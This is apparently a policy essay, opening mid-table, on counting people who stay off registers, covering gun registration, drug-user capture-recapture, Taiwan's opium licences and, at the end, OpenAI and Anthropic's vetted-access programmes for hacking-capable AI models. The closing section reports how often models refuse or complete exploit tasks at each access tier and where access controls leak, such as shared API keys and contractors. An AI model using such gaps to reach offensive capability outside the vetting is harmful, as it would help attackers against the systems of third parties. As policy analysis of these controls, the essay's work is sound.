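| Connecticut, banned rifles, to the start of 2014 | About 50,000 (state police) | Up to 350,000 (industry estimates in the *Hartford Courant*) | 14% at the highest estimate |
| New York, banned rifles and similar guns, to April 2014 | 44,485 (state police) | About 1 million (National Shooting Sports Foundation) | About 4% |
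| United States, pistols with braces, to May 2023 | 255,162 applications (ATF) | 3 million (ATF); 10 to 40 million (Congressional Research Service) | 8.5%; 0.6% to 2.6% |
| New Zealand, banned semi-automatics, to December 2019 | About 56,000 handed in (police) | About 170,000 (Council of Licensed Firearms Owners) | About a third |
| Canada, individual owners, to March 2026 | Over 68,000 declared (Public Safety Canada) | 136,000 (federal budget forecast) | About half |

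Connecticut and New York both required registration after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. The high estimates for both states came largely from the gun industry. Its trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, opposed the laws, and a high estimate supported its case that these rifles were common and that owners were ignoring the law. The estimate could still be right, since manufacturers know how many rifles they sell, but national sales are a poor guide to how many rifles are in one state and still have the banned features. New York's police released their figures only after a lawsuit. The figures showed that 23,847 people had registered the 44,485 guns, or nearly two each, so the number of guns would have been a bad estimate of the number of owners.

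The pistol-brace rule has the widest range of totals. A brace straps a pistol to the shooter's forearm, but many people also rest it against the shoulder. In January 2023 ATF decided that many braced pistols were legally short-barrelled rifles and gave owners until the end of May to register them without paying the usual $200 tax. Owners could also comply by removing the brace, fitting a longer barrel or giving up the gun. ATF had no count of people who did so, so the 8.5% understates compliance by an unknown amount. Court orders also protected some owners when the deadline arrived. In June 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, so owners who had waited no longer had to comply.

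New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms and set up a buy-back after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. The owners' council, which criticised the scheme, estimated that there had been 170,000 banned guns and argued that most had not been handed in. The consultancy KPMG had given the government estimates ranging from about the number eventually collected to several times as many, so the buy-back could have collected almost all the banned guns or missed most of them.

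These shares do not rank the schemes by quality. New Zealand and Canada paid owners and the American schemes did not, which fits the model's prediction that a larger b brings more people into a scheme. But the shares also depend on who estimated the total, and a government could report a better result by adopting a lower estimate.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists developed capture-recapture to estimate the size of a population they cannot count. McElrath (2002), in *Prevalence of Problem Heroin Use in Northern Ireland*, explains it with fish. A researcher catches some fish, tags them and puts them back, then catches a second batch the next day and counts how many have tags. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first day's catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The method works for people if two lists of names take the place of the two catches.

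Let n1 be the number of people on the first list, n2 the number on the second and m the number on both. The estimated population N is

N = n1·n2/m

Suppose a town has 400 people on a register of drug users. In the same year a clinic sees 150 users, and 30 of them are on the register. The register therefore covers 20% of the clinic's patients. If it covers the same share of all users in the town, there are 400 ÷ 0.2 = 2,000 of them, and 1,600 are unregistered. The clinic saw 120 of those 1,600, so the other 1,480 are on neither list.

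Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, because it depends heavily on the number of people on both lists, which was 30. An overlap of 24 would have given an estimate of 2,500, and an overlap of 36 about 1,670. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1,400 to 2,600.

The bigger danger is that being on one list affects a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose the town actually has 2,000 users, but registered users are half as likely as the rest to visit the clinic, perhaps because they get their supply legally. The clinic now sees 15 registered users and 120 unregistered ones. The formula gives 400 × 135 ÷ 15 = 3,600, which is far too high. If clinic doctors instead encourage patients to register, so that twice as many registered users appear there as otherwise would, the clinic sees 60 registered and 120 unregistered users. The estimate drops to 400 × 180 ÷ 60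 = 1,200.

If registered people are k times as likely as unregistered people to appear on the second list, the formula gives the true number of unregistered people divided by k. The true number was 1,600 in both cases, so the formula gave 3,200 in the first, where k was a half, and 800 in the second, where k was two. Because k cannot be estimated from two lists alone, a researcher has to judge it from knowledge of how the lists came about.

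A third list lets researchers test whether any two of the lists overlap more or less than expected, as Hay and Richardson explain in *Estimating the prevalence of drug use using mark-recapture methods*. Their example is Greece, whose national database of people seeking drug treatment is split into three parts because of data protection concerns. In 2012 the three parts together contained 2,283 people aged 25 to 34 who mainly used drugs such as heroin. A model that allowed for a link between two of the lists gave an estimated total of 9,595, with a 95% interval from 8,142 to 11,060.

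Even with three lists, researchers cannot detect every kind of dependence between them, and different statistical models can fit the same lists about equally well while giving very different totals. Researchers also have to assume that nobody enters or leaves the population during the study, that they have matched names correctly and that people within each group have similar chances of appearing on a list. Hay and Richardson also point out that the Greek estimate covers only people who might seek treatment. Users who would never do so cannot appear on any of the three lists, so the estimate leaves them out.

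Even so, the method often gives a better answer than counting only the names on the lists. In 1999, courts and medical services in Taoyuan County, Taiwan, had records of 2,809 male users of illegal drugs. *Prevalence of heroin and methamphetamine male users in the northern Taiwan, 1999–2002* estimated that the county had 16,192 male heroin or methamphetamine users, nearly six times as many. Researchers still use the method and argue about how to do it well. *A comparative analysis of methodological practices used in capture–recapture population size estimation* (Bradley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared approaches using data on opioid addiction in New York State.

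### The British index of addicts

For decades British doctors notified the Home office, the interior ministry, of patients whom they considered addicted to certain drugs. Unlike gun owners on a gun register, drug users did not sign themselves up for the resulting Addicts Index, and McElrath reports that several heroin users in Northern Ireland did not know whether they were on it. Users who feared being known to the state could still stay off the index by avoiding doctors.

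Everyone involved knew that the index was incomplete. Douglas Hurd (1986), then Home Secretary, told Parliament that no reliable estimate of the country's heroin addicts was possible. But he cited 1981 research in two urban areas of England which suggested that the index contained about a fifth of the opioid addicts there. McElrath traces a similar figure for 1983 to the drug researcher Richard Hartnoll and colleagues. Researchers came to estimate the total by multiplying the number of names on the index by five.

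Hartnoll also used capture-recapture in inner north London between 1980 and 1982, with lists from outside the index. In his chapter of *Combining and Comparing Different Estimation Methods*, a collection from the European Union's drug monitoring agency (EMCDDA), he writes that suitable lists were hard to find. He had records from a drug treatment centre, a coroner's court and a hospital for infectious diseases. The police would not supply names, so the team collected reports of court cases from local newspapers.

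The overlaps between lists were all in single figures, so each estimate was very uncertain, but Hartnoll could often say whether it was likely to be too high or too low. The infectious diseases hospital saw only people who injected drugs, and injectors were also more likely to go for treatment, so the overlap with the treatment centre was too large and the estimate too low, especially as more people began to smoke heroin. Court cases brought in people who were less dependent, and some of them went to prison and could not attend the treatment centre, so the overlap between those two lists was smaller and the estimate higher.

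Hartnoll's team also tried two methods that did not need names on both lists. They asked family doctors how many opiate users they saw and what proportion had been to the treatment centre. They also asked more than 100 users how many of their friends used opiates regularly and how many of those had been treated. The users' answers gave totals close to those from capture-recapture. Averaging all the methods, Hartnoll found that the number of regular opiate users nearly doubled between 1980 and 1982. This trend is more trustworthy than any single total because it fits with the falling street price of heroin and the rising number of police seizures in that period.

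McElrath later compared the index with capture-recapture. The United Kingdom's index closed in 1997, but Northern Ireland kept its own, which grew from 78 registered heroin addicts that year to 233 people notified for heroin in 2000. For the year from November 2000, multiplying the number of names on the index by five gave an estimated 1,265 problem heroin users, meaning people whose use caused them health, social or legal difficulties. Capture-recapture gave an estimate of 828, with a 95% interval from 695 to 1,018.

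The index must have contained 253 people, since multiplying by five gave 1,265. If the capture-recapture estimate is right, the correct multiplier for Northern Ireland was about 3.3. A register can miss four-fifths of users in one place and two-thirds in another, depending on how willing people are to see a doctor and how carefully doctors fill in the forms. McElrath doubted that a multiplier based mainly on English research from the 1980s suited Northern Ireland in 2001. She still wanted to keep the index, because checking the multiplier from time to time might be a cheap way to track the number of users. Press reports from the same period put the number of heroin addicts in the town of Ballymena at 1,000 to 1,500, more than her central estimate for all of Northern Ireland.

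### Counting the users of a restricted AI model

Anyone estimating the number of unregistered users of a restricted AI model must first decide whom to count. Counting everyone who used the model in March, for example, is more workable than counting everyone with access, which would include people who have forgotten they have an account. The period should be short because people start and stop using AI models far more quickly than they start and stop using heroin.

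The provider's register of verified users could serve as the first list, but the second has to come from somewhere else. The provider's payment records or customer support messages would be a bad choice because they come from the same accounts and would overlap with the register almost completely. The estimate would then be close to the number already registered, and the provider might wrongly conclude that very few users were unregistered.

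A random survey of people likely to use the model would be better. For a model with strong hacking abilities, researchers could sample members of a professional body for security specialists and ask each whether they had used the model in March and, if so, whether they were registered. Nobody would have to match names, as in Hartnoll's survey of doctors. Suppose 150 say they used the model and 30 of those say they were registered. If the register contains 400 members of that body, the estimate is again 2,000 users in the body. It would not cover users in other professions or criminals who belong to no association.

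Unregistered users have a reason to lie in the survey. If half of them deny using the model, k is two and the researchers will find only half of the unregistered users. An anonymous survey would reduce the problem. Researchers could also use the London team's other idea and ask people about their colleagues, which is less risky to answer honestly. Software flaw reports that mention the model could serve as another list, but unregistered users would be less likely to mention it because they would be admitting to a breach. The list would then contain too high a share of registered users and give a low estimate.

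With an open-weight model, there may be no register to start from. A government could compare the accounts that downloaded the weights from a hosting website with the cloud customers who run the model on rented computers. Matching them would be difficult because the same person may use a work address for one and a private address for the other. In the example of the 400 names, missing a third of the true matches would reduce the overlap from 30 to 20 and raise the estimate from 2,000 to 3,000. Anyone who got the file from a friend and runs it at home would be on neither list.

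Counting accounts would be simpler but unreliable, because one person can have several accounts and a company can put a whole department on one. For example, 1,000 accounts might include 600 belonging to 300 people with two each, 390 belonging to people with one each, and 10 company accounts with 50 users each, for a total of 1,190 users. If each company account had 500 users, the total would be 5,690. Apps that send their own customers' requests through a single account widen the gap between accounts and users, and some accounts are fraudulent and use invented names.

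Download counts are an even less accurate measure of how many people use a model. A company's servers may download the same weights every time they restart, adding thousands to the total without adding a user. Some people download a model out of curiosity and never run it. Downloads can also undercount users, because one download can supply an entire university and people can pass on copies that the hosting website does not record.

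## What happens after a register closes

Officials can seldom check an estimate of unregistered users, because those users rarely come forward all at once. Many did in Taiwan in 1929, when the Japanese colonial government reopened its register of opium smokers. The government had closed the register in 1908, and the number of names on it had fallen for two decades. When it reopened, more people applied without a licence than with one.

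### Licensing opium smokers in Taiwan

When Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, smoking opium was a crime in Japan but legal and common on the island. The health official Gotō Shinpei warned that soldiers would have to impose a ban by force and that some would die doing it. He proposed supplying existing smokers instead and letting the habit die out over decades (Turton 2016, in *Paper on Parade*, summarising an economics paper).

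The Taiwan Opium Law, in force from 1 April 1897, gave the government a monopoly on importing, making and supplying opium. According to Brett's *Early Twentieth Century Narcotics Control* (2011), applicants received a licence and a ration book once a doctor confirmed that they were addicted. Smoking without a licence could bring up to three years in prison. Licensing spread slowly across the island, starting in Taipei in March 1897 and reaching Tainan, in the south, only in September, according to Ko's *A Preliminary Study on the Evolution of Taiwan's Criminal Policies of Drugs*.

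Officials thought the island had about 170,000 addicts, but they registered only 95,449 in 1897, when the army had not yet subdued the whole territory. To raise the number, they soon loosened the guidelines for the medical test, and doctors certified occasional smokers as well. By September 1900 the register held 169,064 people, about 6% of the population. That total is very close to the original estimate, but it does not show that officials had found nearly every addict, because many of those registered were not addicted. Some did not smoke at all and had applied so that the police would leave them alone when they sat with friends who smoked.

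More rounds of licensing followed, but sources differ on the dates. Turton gives 1903 and 1908. Brett, following the historian Jennings, describes a drive that ended in 1905, by which time officials had registered 220,657 people in total and 130,476 remained on the list.

Claude MacDonald, the British ambassador in Tokyo, described the last round in a despatch. The police told village and ward heads that unlicensed smokers had one final chance to apply, and about 17,400 people did. The police then fined them between 2 and 20 yen each. Anyone who could not pay received five strokes on the feet for every yen of the fine. Some 15,870 applicants then received licences. The others were under twenty, and officials made them give up opium or sent them for treatment. MacDonald's informant, a Mr Chalmers, had heard that the fines raised between 100,000 and 200,000 yen. Chalmers thought them illegal,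 because the law prescribed only prison or corporal punishment for unlicensed smoking. He may have been wrong, since Brett's summary of the 1897 law includes fines.

The episode can be dated to 1908 from the register totals. MacDonald added the new licences from the "recent raid" to a total of 113,165 at the end of 1907. Brett gives the same figure for the start of 1908, when the register grew by 6,826 to 119,991. If nearly 15,900 people joined and the total rose by only 6,826, about 9,000 must have left. That fits MacDonald's report of more than 8,000 deaths a year among licensed smokers.

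In terms of the registration model, these applicants learned the true value of r, the harm from being known to the state, only after they had applied. Anyone who saw a neighbour beaten for accepting the offer had good reason to distrust the next offer.

### The shrinking list

Japan issued no new licences after 1908, the Taipei Times reports, and by the end of 1920 only 49,031 licensed smokers remained. The register had shrunk by an average of 6% a year since its peak in 1900, and by about 7% a year since 1908, when the last large group joined.

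Officials then forecast that the last licensed smoker would be gone in about fifteen years. Around 4,000 licensed smokers had died each year over the previous decade. At that pace the register would have emptied in twelve years, but officials allowed for fewer deaths as the number of smokers fell.

A register that loses 6% of its remaining names every year never quite empties. At that rate, Taiwan would still have had about 19,400 licensed opium smokers in 1935. It had 14,644, because nobody young was joining the register and by 1929 the average licensed smoker was over fifty. The officials were somewhat too optimistic, and their forecast covered only people with licences.

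### The secret smokers of 1929

Japan had signed an international opium convention at Geneva in 1925, and the colonial government revised its law to match in December 1928. The new law closed the remaining opium dens and banned possession of dross, the residue left in the pipe, which poorer smokers reused. It also made smoking without a licence punishable by up to three years in prison with hard labour and removed the option of a fine.

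On 18 December 1929 the government ordered a new registration. Brett reports that 48,991 smokers applied and that 25,527 of them had been smoking illegally. The other 23,464 were evidently existing licence holders. The figure of 25,527 is a minimum because it excludes illegal smokers who did not apply.

Doctors examined applicants more strictly than before, keeping them under police supervision for ten hours and watching for withdrawal symptoms, which show how dependent a person is. Historians disagree about what happened next, partly because they count different groups.

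| Count | People covered | Licensed | Sent for treatment | Told to stop | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, in Brett; League of Nations, in Ko | 25,527 new applicants | 7,170 | 12,156 | 6,201 | Not given |
| Jennings, in Brett | 25,527 new applicants | 5,518 | 13,584 | 6,209 | 216 |
| Hsu, in Brett | All 48,991 | 23,845 | 17,468 | 7,454 | 224 |

Each row adds up to the number of people it covers. Hsu's figures are larger because they include smokers who already had licences. The first two rows cover the same applicants and most likely differ because they were counted at different times. Liu's figures match those of the League of Nations investigators and appear to record the doctors' first decisions. Jennings's figures include people who died, which suggests they were counted later, after officials had moved some of the newly licensed smokers into treatment. Across the two counts, between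 a fifth and just over a quarter of the secret smokers got a licence, about half went for treatment, and officials ordered about a quarter to stop.

If the figures from Jennings and Hsu come from the same count, some existing licence holders also lost their licences in the drive. Subtracting one row from the other leaves about 3,900 of them sent for treatment and 1,200 told to stop, together more than a fifth of the old register.

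The Taipei Times writes that the government decided to license about 25,000 additional users, but that was roughly the number who applied, and far fewer received licences. People at the time also used the larger figure. The historian Lien Heng defended the plan in a newspaper by arguing that 25,000 more licences would cover only 0.5% of the population, and the Taiwanese elite ostracised him for it.

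### Where the secret smokers came from

The 25,527 unlicensed smokers who applied in 1929 could have been legacy users who had avoided every earlier drive, or people who took up opium after the register closed. A rough calculation suggests that many were newcomers. Between 1908 and 1929 the number of licensed smokers fell by about four-fifths, from 119,991 to 23,464. If unlicensed smokers had died or quit at the same rate, there would have been about 130,000 of them in 1908. Taiwan would then have had about 250,000 smokers that year, far more than the 170,000 addicts officials had estimated in 1897. Most of the applicants had therefore probably started later, or had once held licences and given them up but kept smoking.

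People had also been joining the list long before 1929. MacDonald started from 165,752 licensed smokers at the end of 1900 and subtracted 56,000 deaths over seven years, which left 109,752. Official figures also showed that more than 12,000 people had quit by 1905. Without newcomers, there should have been fewer than 98,000 licensed smokers at the end of 1907, but there were 113,165. At least 15,000 people must have joined in those years, before the drive of 1908 added a similar number.

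Smugglers brought opium from China to supply the secret smokers. Taiwan had no coastguard, and customs boats could patrol only the main ports and a few miles beyond. The authorities seized 548 kilograms in 1927, 696 in 1928 and 1,479 in 1929. The League's investigators estimated that dealers sold about 32,000 kilograms illegally in 1929, almost exactly as much as the monopoly sold. If so, the authorities seized less than 5% of the illegal opium. Brett reached a similar total by assuming that secret smokers used as much as licensed ones. Nobody measured that, and people who had to hide the habit may have smoked less.

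The rising price of legal opium created an opportunity for smugglers. A 375-gram tin cost 10 yen wholesale in 1901 and 40 yen in 1919, and in 1928 the government withdrew its cheapest grade. The poet Chang Lijun, a licensed smoker, complained in verse in 1925 that official prices had made him give up opium. Others in his position may have turned to smugglers, although Brett could not establish whether smuggled opium was cheaper.

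The government's critics preferred revenue as the explanation. Opium supplied 46% of the colonial government's income in 1898. In 1918 it brought in 8.1 million yen, nearly twice as much as in 1900, although the number of licensed smokers had fallen by two-thirds. Cui argues in *The opium problem in colonial Taiwan and its historical back ground* that putting revenue first greatly delayed the end of smoking. The retail system supports this view. Shopkeepers earned a commission on every sale, and Brett found no requirement that they record who bought the opium, so they could profit from selling to people without licences. The neighbourhood heads who surveyed smokers for the government often ran these shops.

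But the treasury earned nothing from smuggled opium, which competed with the government's own. A government interested only in money would have overlooked diversion from licensed shops and cracked down on smugglers. By 1930, opium also supplied only 4.4% of revenue. The wish for income explains the loose control of shops in the early years much better than it explains the large illegal trade in 1929.

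The police did not pursue unlicensed smokers hard either. According to a 1931 account that Brett cites, they already knew most of those who came forward. Ko's prison figures include only 32 people in custody for opium offences at the end of 1928. That number understates enforcement, because from 1904 local officials could punish minor offences without a trial. In 1931 they dealt with 1,864 people for opium offences in this way and fined more than two-thirds of them. Still, the American journalist Edgar Snow saw people smoking in full view of the street in Taipei in 1930. Officers who left quiet smokers alone avoided trouble in a colony that Japan had taken by force, and they may sometimes have taken bribes.

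These explanations are compatible. High prices and a closed list created customers for smugglers, the coast was open, and the police had few reasons to interfere. It is unclear how much each one mattered, since nobody seems to have asked the 25,527 applicants when they started smoking or where they bought their opium.

### Doubts about the official figures

Much of what historians know about the register comes from Kaku Sagatarō, a colonial official who Brett suspects may have been involved in illegal drug trafficking. The numbers also conflict. Jennings says the register grew only in 1908, but Takekoshi, writing at the time, says it grew by 7,576 in 1902. According to official figures, 37,072 people gave up opium in 1901, most of them under the influence of a religious movement that the authorities later suppressed. MacDonald put the total for 1900 to 1905 at just over 12,000. Many who stopped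 in 1901 may have started again, but the two figures cannot both measure lasting abstinence.

Opium imports rose by nearly half between 1917 and 1920, even though recorded consumption fell by about a fifth between 1917 and 1919. Some of the extra opium was probably made into morphine rather than smoked. Cui explains that the government had been producing crude morphine since 1915 and selling it to a favoured drug company.

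Sales to licensed smokers are a poor guide to how many people smoked without a licence. Brett noticed that purchases per licence rose during the First World War, when opium was scarce, and took the increase to mean that unlicensed smokers were getting official opium through people with licences. This implied that about 15% of smokers were unlicensed. The estimate includes only unlicensed smokers who turned to official opium when smuggled supplies ran short, so it would have missed anyone whose smuggler kept delivering.

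### Treatment and urine tests

The physician Du Congming had already proposed a hospital for addicts in August 1929, after studying addiction in Korea, Manchuria and Shanghai. The Taiwan People's Party, which wanted immediate prohibition, saw the new licences as a way to sell more opium, and in early January 1930 it telegraphed the League of Nations to complain. The government opened a temporary clinic on 15 January. Brett thinks the protest and the League's coming visit made the government act faster. The Taipei Times doubts that the telegram brought the League's investigators, who were already on an eight-month tour of Asia and reached Taiwan on 19 February.

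Patients stopped smoking opium at once and received small, decreasing doses of morphine, with pills to ease withdrawal, according to *Eradication of opium smoking in Taiwan during the Japanese colonial period (1895-1945)*. Treatment usually took one or two months. Some patients smuggled in opium pills, pretended to be cured or ran away. The clinics discharged about 17,000 people in their first four years. A 1934 report on 7,727 of them found that 46% were not taking opium. The rest needed supervision or more treatment.

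By 1933 Du had found a way to detect opium in urine, and in 1937 he published a similar method for morphine. Until then, officials had to catch smokers with a pipe or wait for withdrawal symptoms. A urine test gave them evidence of use whether or not a person had registered, though they still had to decide whom to test.

After the drive, the register shrank by about 10% a year, from 23,845 people to 7,560 in 1941. Turton gives 3,624 addicts at the end of 1942. Treatment probably contributed, but so did old age, and the available figures do not separate their effects. Smoking became rare soon after the Second World War, so the policy did end in near-eradication, but this took about fifty years and involved a second registration and compulsory treatment that its designers had not planned. There is no comparable count of secret smokers after 1929 to show how quickly their number fell.

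### Ceylon's smaller register

The British colony of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, registered its opium smokers from 1910, which Hong Kong refused to do. Briercliffe's *Memorandum on the Control of Opium Smoking in Ceylon* (1931) reports that sales rose until 1914, when officials stopped accepting applications from new smokers. They added nobody to the register after 1921. The number of people registered only for smoking opium fell by about 5% a year, from 780 in 1920 to 447 in 1930, which was a little slower than in Taiwan.

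Ceylon paid its opium sellers a fixed salary, so they earned nothing from extra sales. From 1928 it also cut each smoker's ration by 5% of the original amount every year, which would bring all rations to zero and end legal supply after 1947. Taiwan had set no such date and was waiting for its licensed smokers to die.

Ceylon's count also had gaps. None of its Chinese residents had registered. Briercliffe, who directed the colony's medical services, wrote that nobody had detected illegal imports of smoking opium in twenty years. In the same correspondence, the head of police reported 421 detections of illegal opium possession or trafficking in 1930 alone and said police had confiscated 81 pounds. Both statements can be true, because the police figures covered all kinds of opium, including the kind many people in Ceylon ate. Unlike Taiwan, Ceylon never reopened its list, so there is no count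 of the smokers who stayed off it.

### American machine guns

In 2016, thirty years after the American register closed to new civilian machine guns, ATF counted 175,977 older ones that private people could still lawfully transfer. Because that supply cannot grow, buyers have bid up prices. An M16 rifle that cost roughly $1,000 in the mid-1980s now commonly sells for more than $30,000, about ten times as much after inflation.

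Registered machine guns almost never appear in recorded crime. The best-known case is from 1988, when a police officer in Dayton, Ohio, murdered an informant with his own registered submachine gun. Writers on the subject usually find only one or two other killings since registration began in 1934. There is no complete official tally, so the true number may be somewhat higher. Closing the register in 1986 does little to explain this record, because crime with registered guns was already rare. Buyers go through a background check and a long wait, and someone who has paid $30,000 for a gun has a lot to lose.

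Criminals who want automatic fire can get it far more cheaply. A conversion device, often called a switch or an auto sear, is a small part that makes an ordinary pistol or rifle keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger. Sellers abroad have offered switches for about $20, and people also print them at home from files shared online. Federal law counts the device as a machine gun even when it is not attached to anything, so a private person cannot lawfully register a new one.

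ATF took 814 conversion devices into custody between 2012 and 2016, and 5,454 between 2017 and 2021. The number that police recovered and sent for tracing, which ATF counts separately, rose nearly ninefold, from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023, according to figures the bureau published in January 2025. Some of the increase may reflect officers learning to recognise a part the size of a coin, but the growth is too large and too steady for better training alone to explain.

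The closed register also affected owners of bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to imitate automatic fire. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, ATF issued a rule classifying them as machine guns. It had estimated that Americans owned between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks, possibly more than all the transferable machine guns on the register. Owners had bought them legally, but the government could not register the devices because the register had closed in 1986, so owners had to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court overturned the rule in June 2024, holding that a bump stock does not turn a rifle into a machine gun.

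### What a falling count can show

A closed register measures only registered use, which is just part of total use. In both countries the register stopped growing while people got the drug or weapon they wanted from a supply it did not cover. The link between closure and illegal supply is stronger in Taiwan, where licensed and secret smokers wanted the same drug and some probably moved from one group to the other. In the United States, cheap manufacturing explains the surge in switches better than the closure does, because the surge came three decades after the register closed and few people who buy a $20 switch would otherwise have bought a registered M16.

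Smoking very probably became much less common in Taiwan between 1900 and 1929, but the register exaggerated the decline. Licensed smokers fell from 6.2% of the population to 0.6%, but adding the secret smokers who came forward doubles the 1929 figure to 1.2%. A company that restricts an AI model could likewise overestimate the decline in use from its list of verified users if customers left to run an open-weight model at home.

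A second measure helps if it does not depend on people registering. Opium seizures in Taiwan nearly tripled between 1927 and 1929, before the secret smokers applied, although a rise in seizures can also mean that customs officers are working harder. The colonial government had earlier relied on the count of registered smokers. Brett reports that it dropped opium from school textbooks after 1914 because gradual prohibition seemed to be succeeding.

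## Checking who may use a hosted AI model

Taiwan's opium shops did not have to record who bought from them. A company that hosts an AI model can log every request, so it knows far more about what its customers do, but it still has to find out who they are and what they intend. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a programme to decide which customers could use their models' hacking abilities. In June the US government briefly added a nationality test.

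Both programmes deal with cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let intruders into a system. A programmer may ask in order to fix the flaws, and a thief in order to exploit them. The model may help the thief if it answers, but refusing would get in the programmer's way. A trusted access programme tries to tell the two apart by checking the customer.

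### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and a more permissive option for a few invited organisations. In April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

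In April individuals applied online and organisations went through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Both routes now have more steps. Individuals must have a paid plan, extra account security and a hardware security key, a small device they need with them to sign in, before they can start the identity check. Anyone the check shows to be under 18 is refused access. Organisations fill in a form and complete a business check through the verification company Persona, and OpenAI then decides whether they are suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

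OpenAI may also ask applicants about their experience and the security work they plan to do. Members must promise to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. That promise is much harder to check than a passport, because stolen code looks the same as the user's own. The identity check probably does more to deter misuse than to detect bad intentions, since a member who attacks somebody has already given OpenAI a real name.

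Successful applicants get access to one of several levels.

| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing; normal safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, and a few individuals by exception | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals from more of the general models |
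| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's strongest security model |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Only customers who already had it | An older security model |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the models' responses differed under the programme's earlier set of access levels. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published flaw. For a member of the programme, it wrote the attack but declined to aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live site and tried it on a test server.

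Red access gives far more help with advanced work than Blue access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models carried out requests such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. A self-employed tester who passes every check for Blue therefore gets almost no more help with these tasks than a member of the public. Blue is more useful for routine defence, where the filters around the model often block legitimate requests.

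OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit these customers' access to its more permissive models because it would see less of what they did. Daybreak membership does not include zero data retention. For GPT-6 Cyber, released to a small group in November, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

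OpenAI can withdraw access without closing a customer's ordinary account. It warns individual members that they may lose approval if they turn off the extra account security or no longer have a suitable key. Turning the security back on does not restore access, so they have to apply again. When OpenAI announced the hardware key requirement in August, it gave existing individual members until 1 October to get one.

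OpenAI keeps a small, separate register of users for GPT-5.5-Cyber. It accepts no new users and will remove the model from the API on 1 February 2027. Existing users can move to a newer and more capable model, so they will lose little when this one is removed.

### Verified individuals and chosen institutions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which first gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations Anthropic had picked itself, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* put the number of organisations at 40 or more and noted that there was no full public list. In June Anthropic began adding about 150 organisations, all of which had to meet its security criteria. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) gives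 the resulting total as roughly 200. By the time of this expansion, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

OpenAI presented its programme as more open. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN that the company did not think it should be the only judge of who gets its tools (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Baker wanted to reach defenders beyond the biggest companies, and OpenAI invited federal, state and local agencies to apply. The agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Even so, most of the organisations OpenAI named in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were large, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia.

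A short list lets a company check each organisation closely. A bank has a security department and a reputation to protect, and Anthropic can call someone there if it sees a strange request. But a short list of organisations can still include many users. If 50 organisations each give access to 200 employees, 10,000 people can use the model, which could be more than the "thousands" of individuals OpenAI planned to verify one by one.

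Individual verification can admit a volunteer who maintains important free software and has no employer to apply for her. It also gives outsiders some idea of how to get access. But a criminal with a clean record and a valid passport may also pass, and the AI company knows much less about him than about a bank.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for approved organisations, as it explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it relaunched the programme with three tiers that security teams can apply to. It said that Glasswing members, who had been on a separate short list for six months, would move into the Specialized Access tier. OpenAI meanwhile reserves its most permissive models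 almost entirely for organisations.

### People behind an approved account

When a bank joins Daybreak, OpenAI checks the bank, and the bank decides which employees get access. The bank's administrators must turn on the extra abilities, and OpenAI advises doing this only for particular roles. If an administrator turns them on for everyone, marketing staff can use them too.

Software that connects through the API identifies itself with a key, a string of characters that belongs to a project. Any employee or program with a copy of the key can send requests under the project's approval, so the log may record which project made a request but not which person. OpenAI has tightened access to GPT-6 Cyber by requiring, by default, that requests come from approved network addresses.

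Contractors are harder to classify. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to work by an organisation's "own authorized team", which leaves the organisation to decide whether that includes contractors. A contractor may work for several clients at once and keep an access key after leaving one of them. Outsiders may also gain access through a vendor's systems, and Anthropic investigated a report that this had happened with Mythos Preview.

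OpenAI can see least about the customers of other companies' products, who may all reach its model through one account. It acknowledged in April that it may have less information about the user, setting and purpose of a request made through a third-party platform. Daybreak's ordinary terms now forbid members from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders. Customers who reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud service still need OpenAI's approval for Daybreak.

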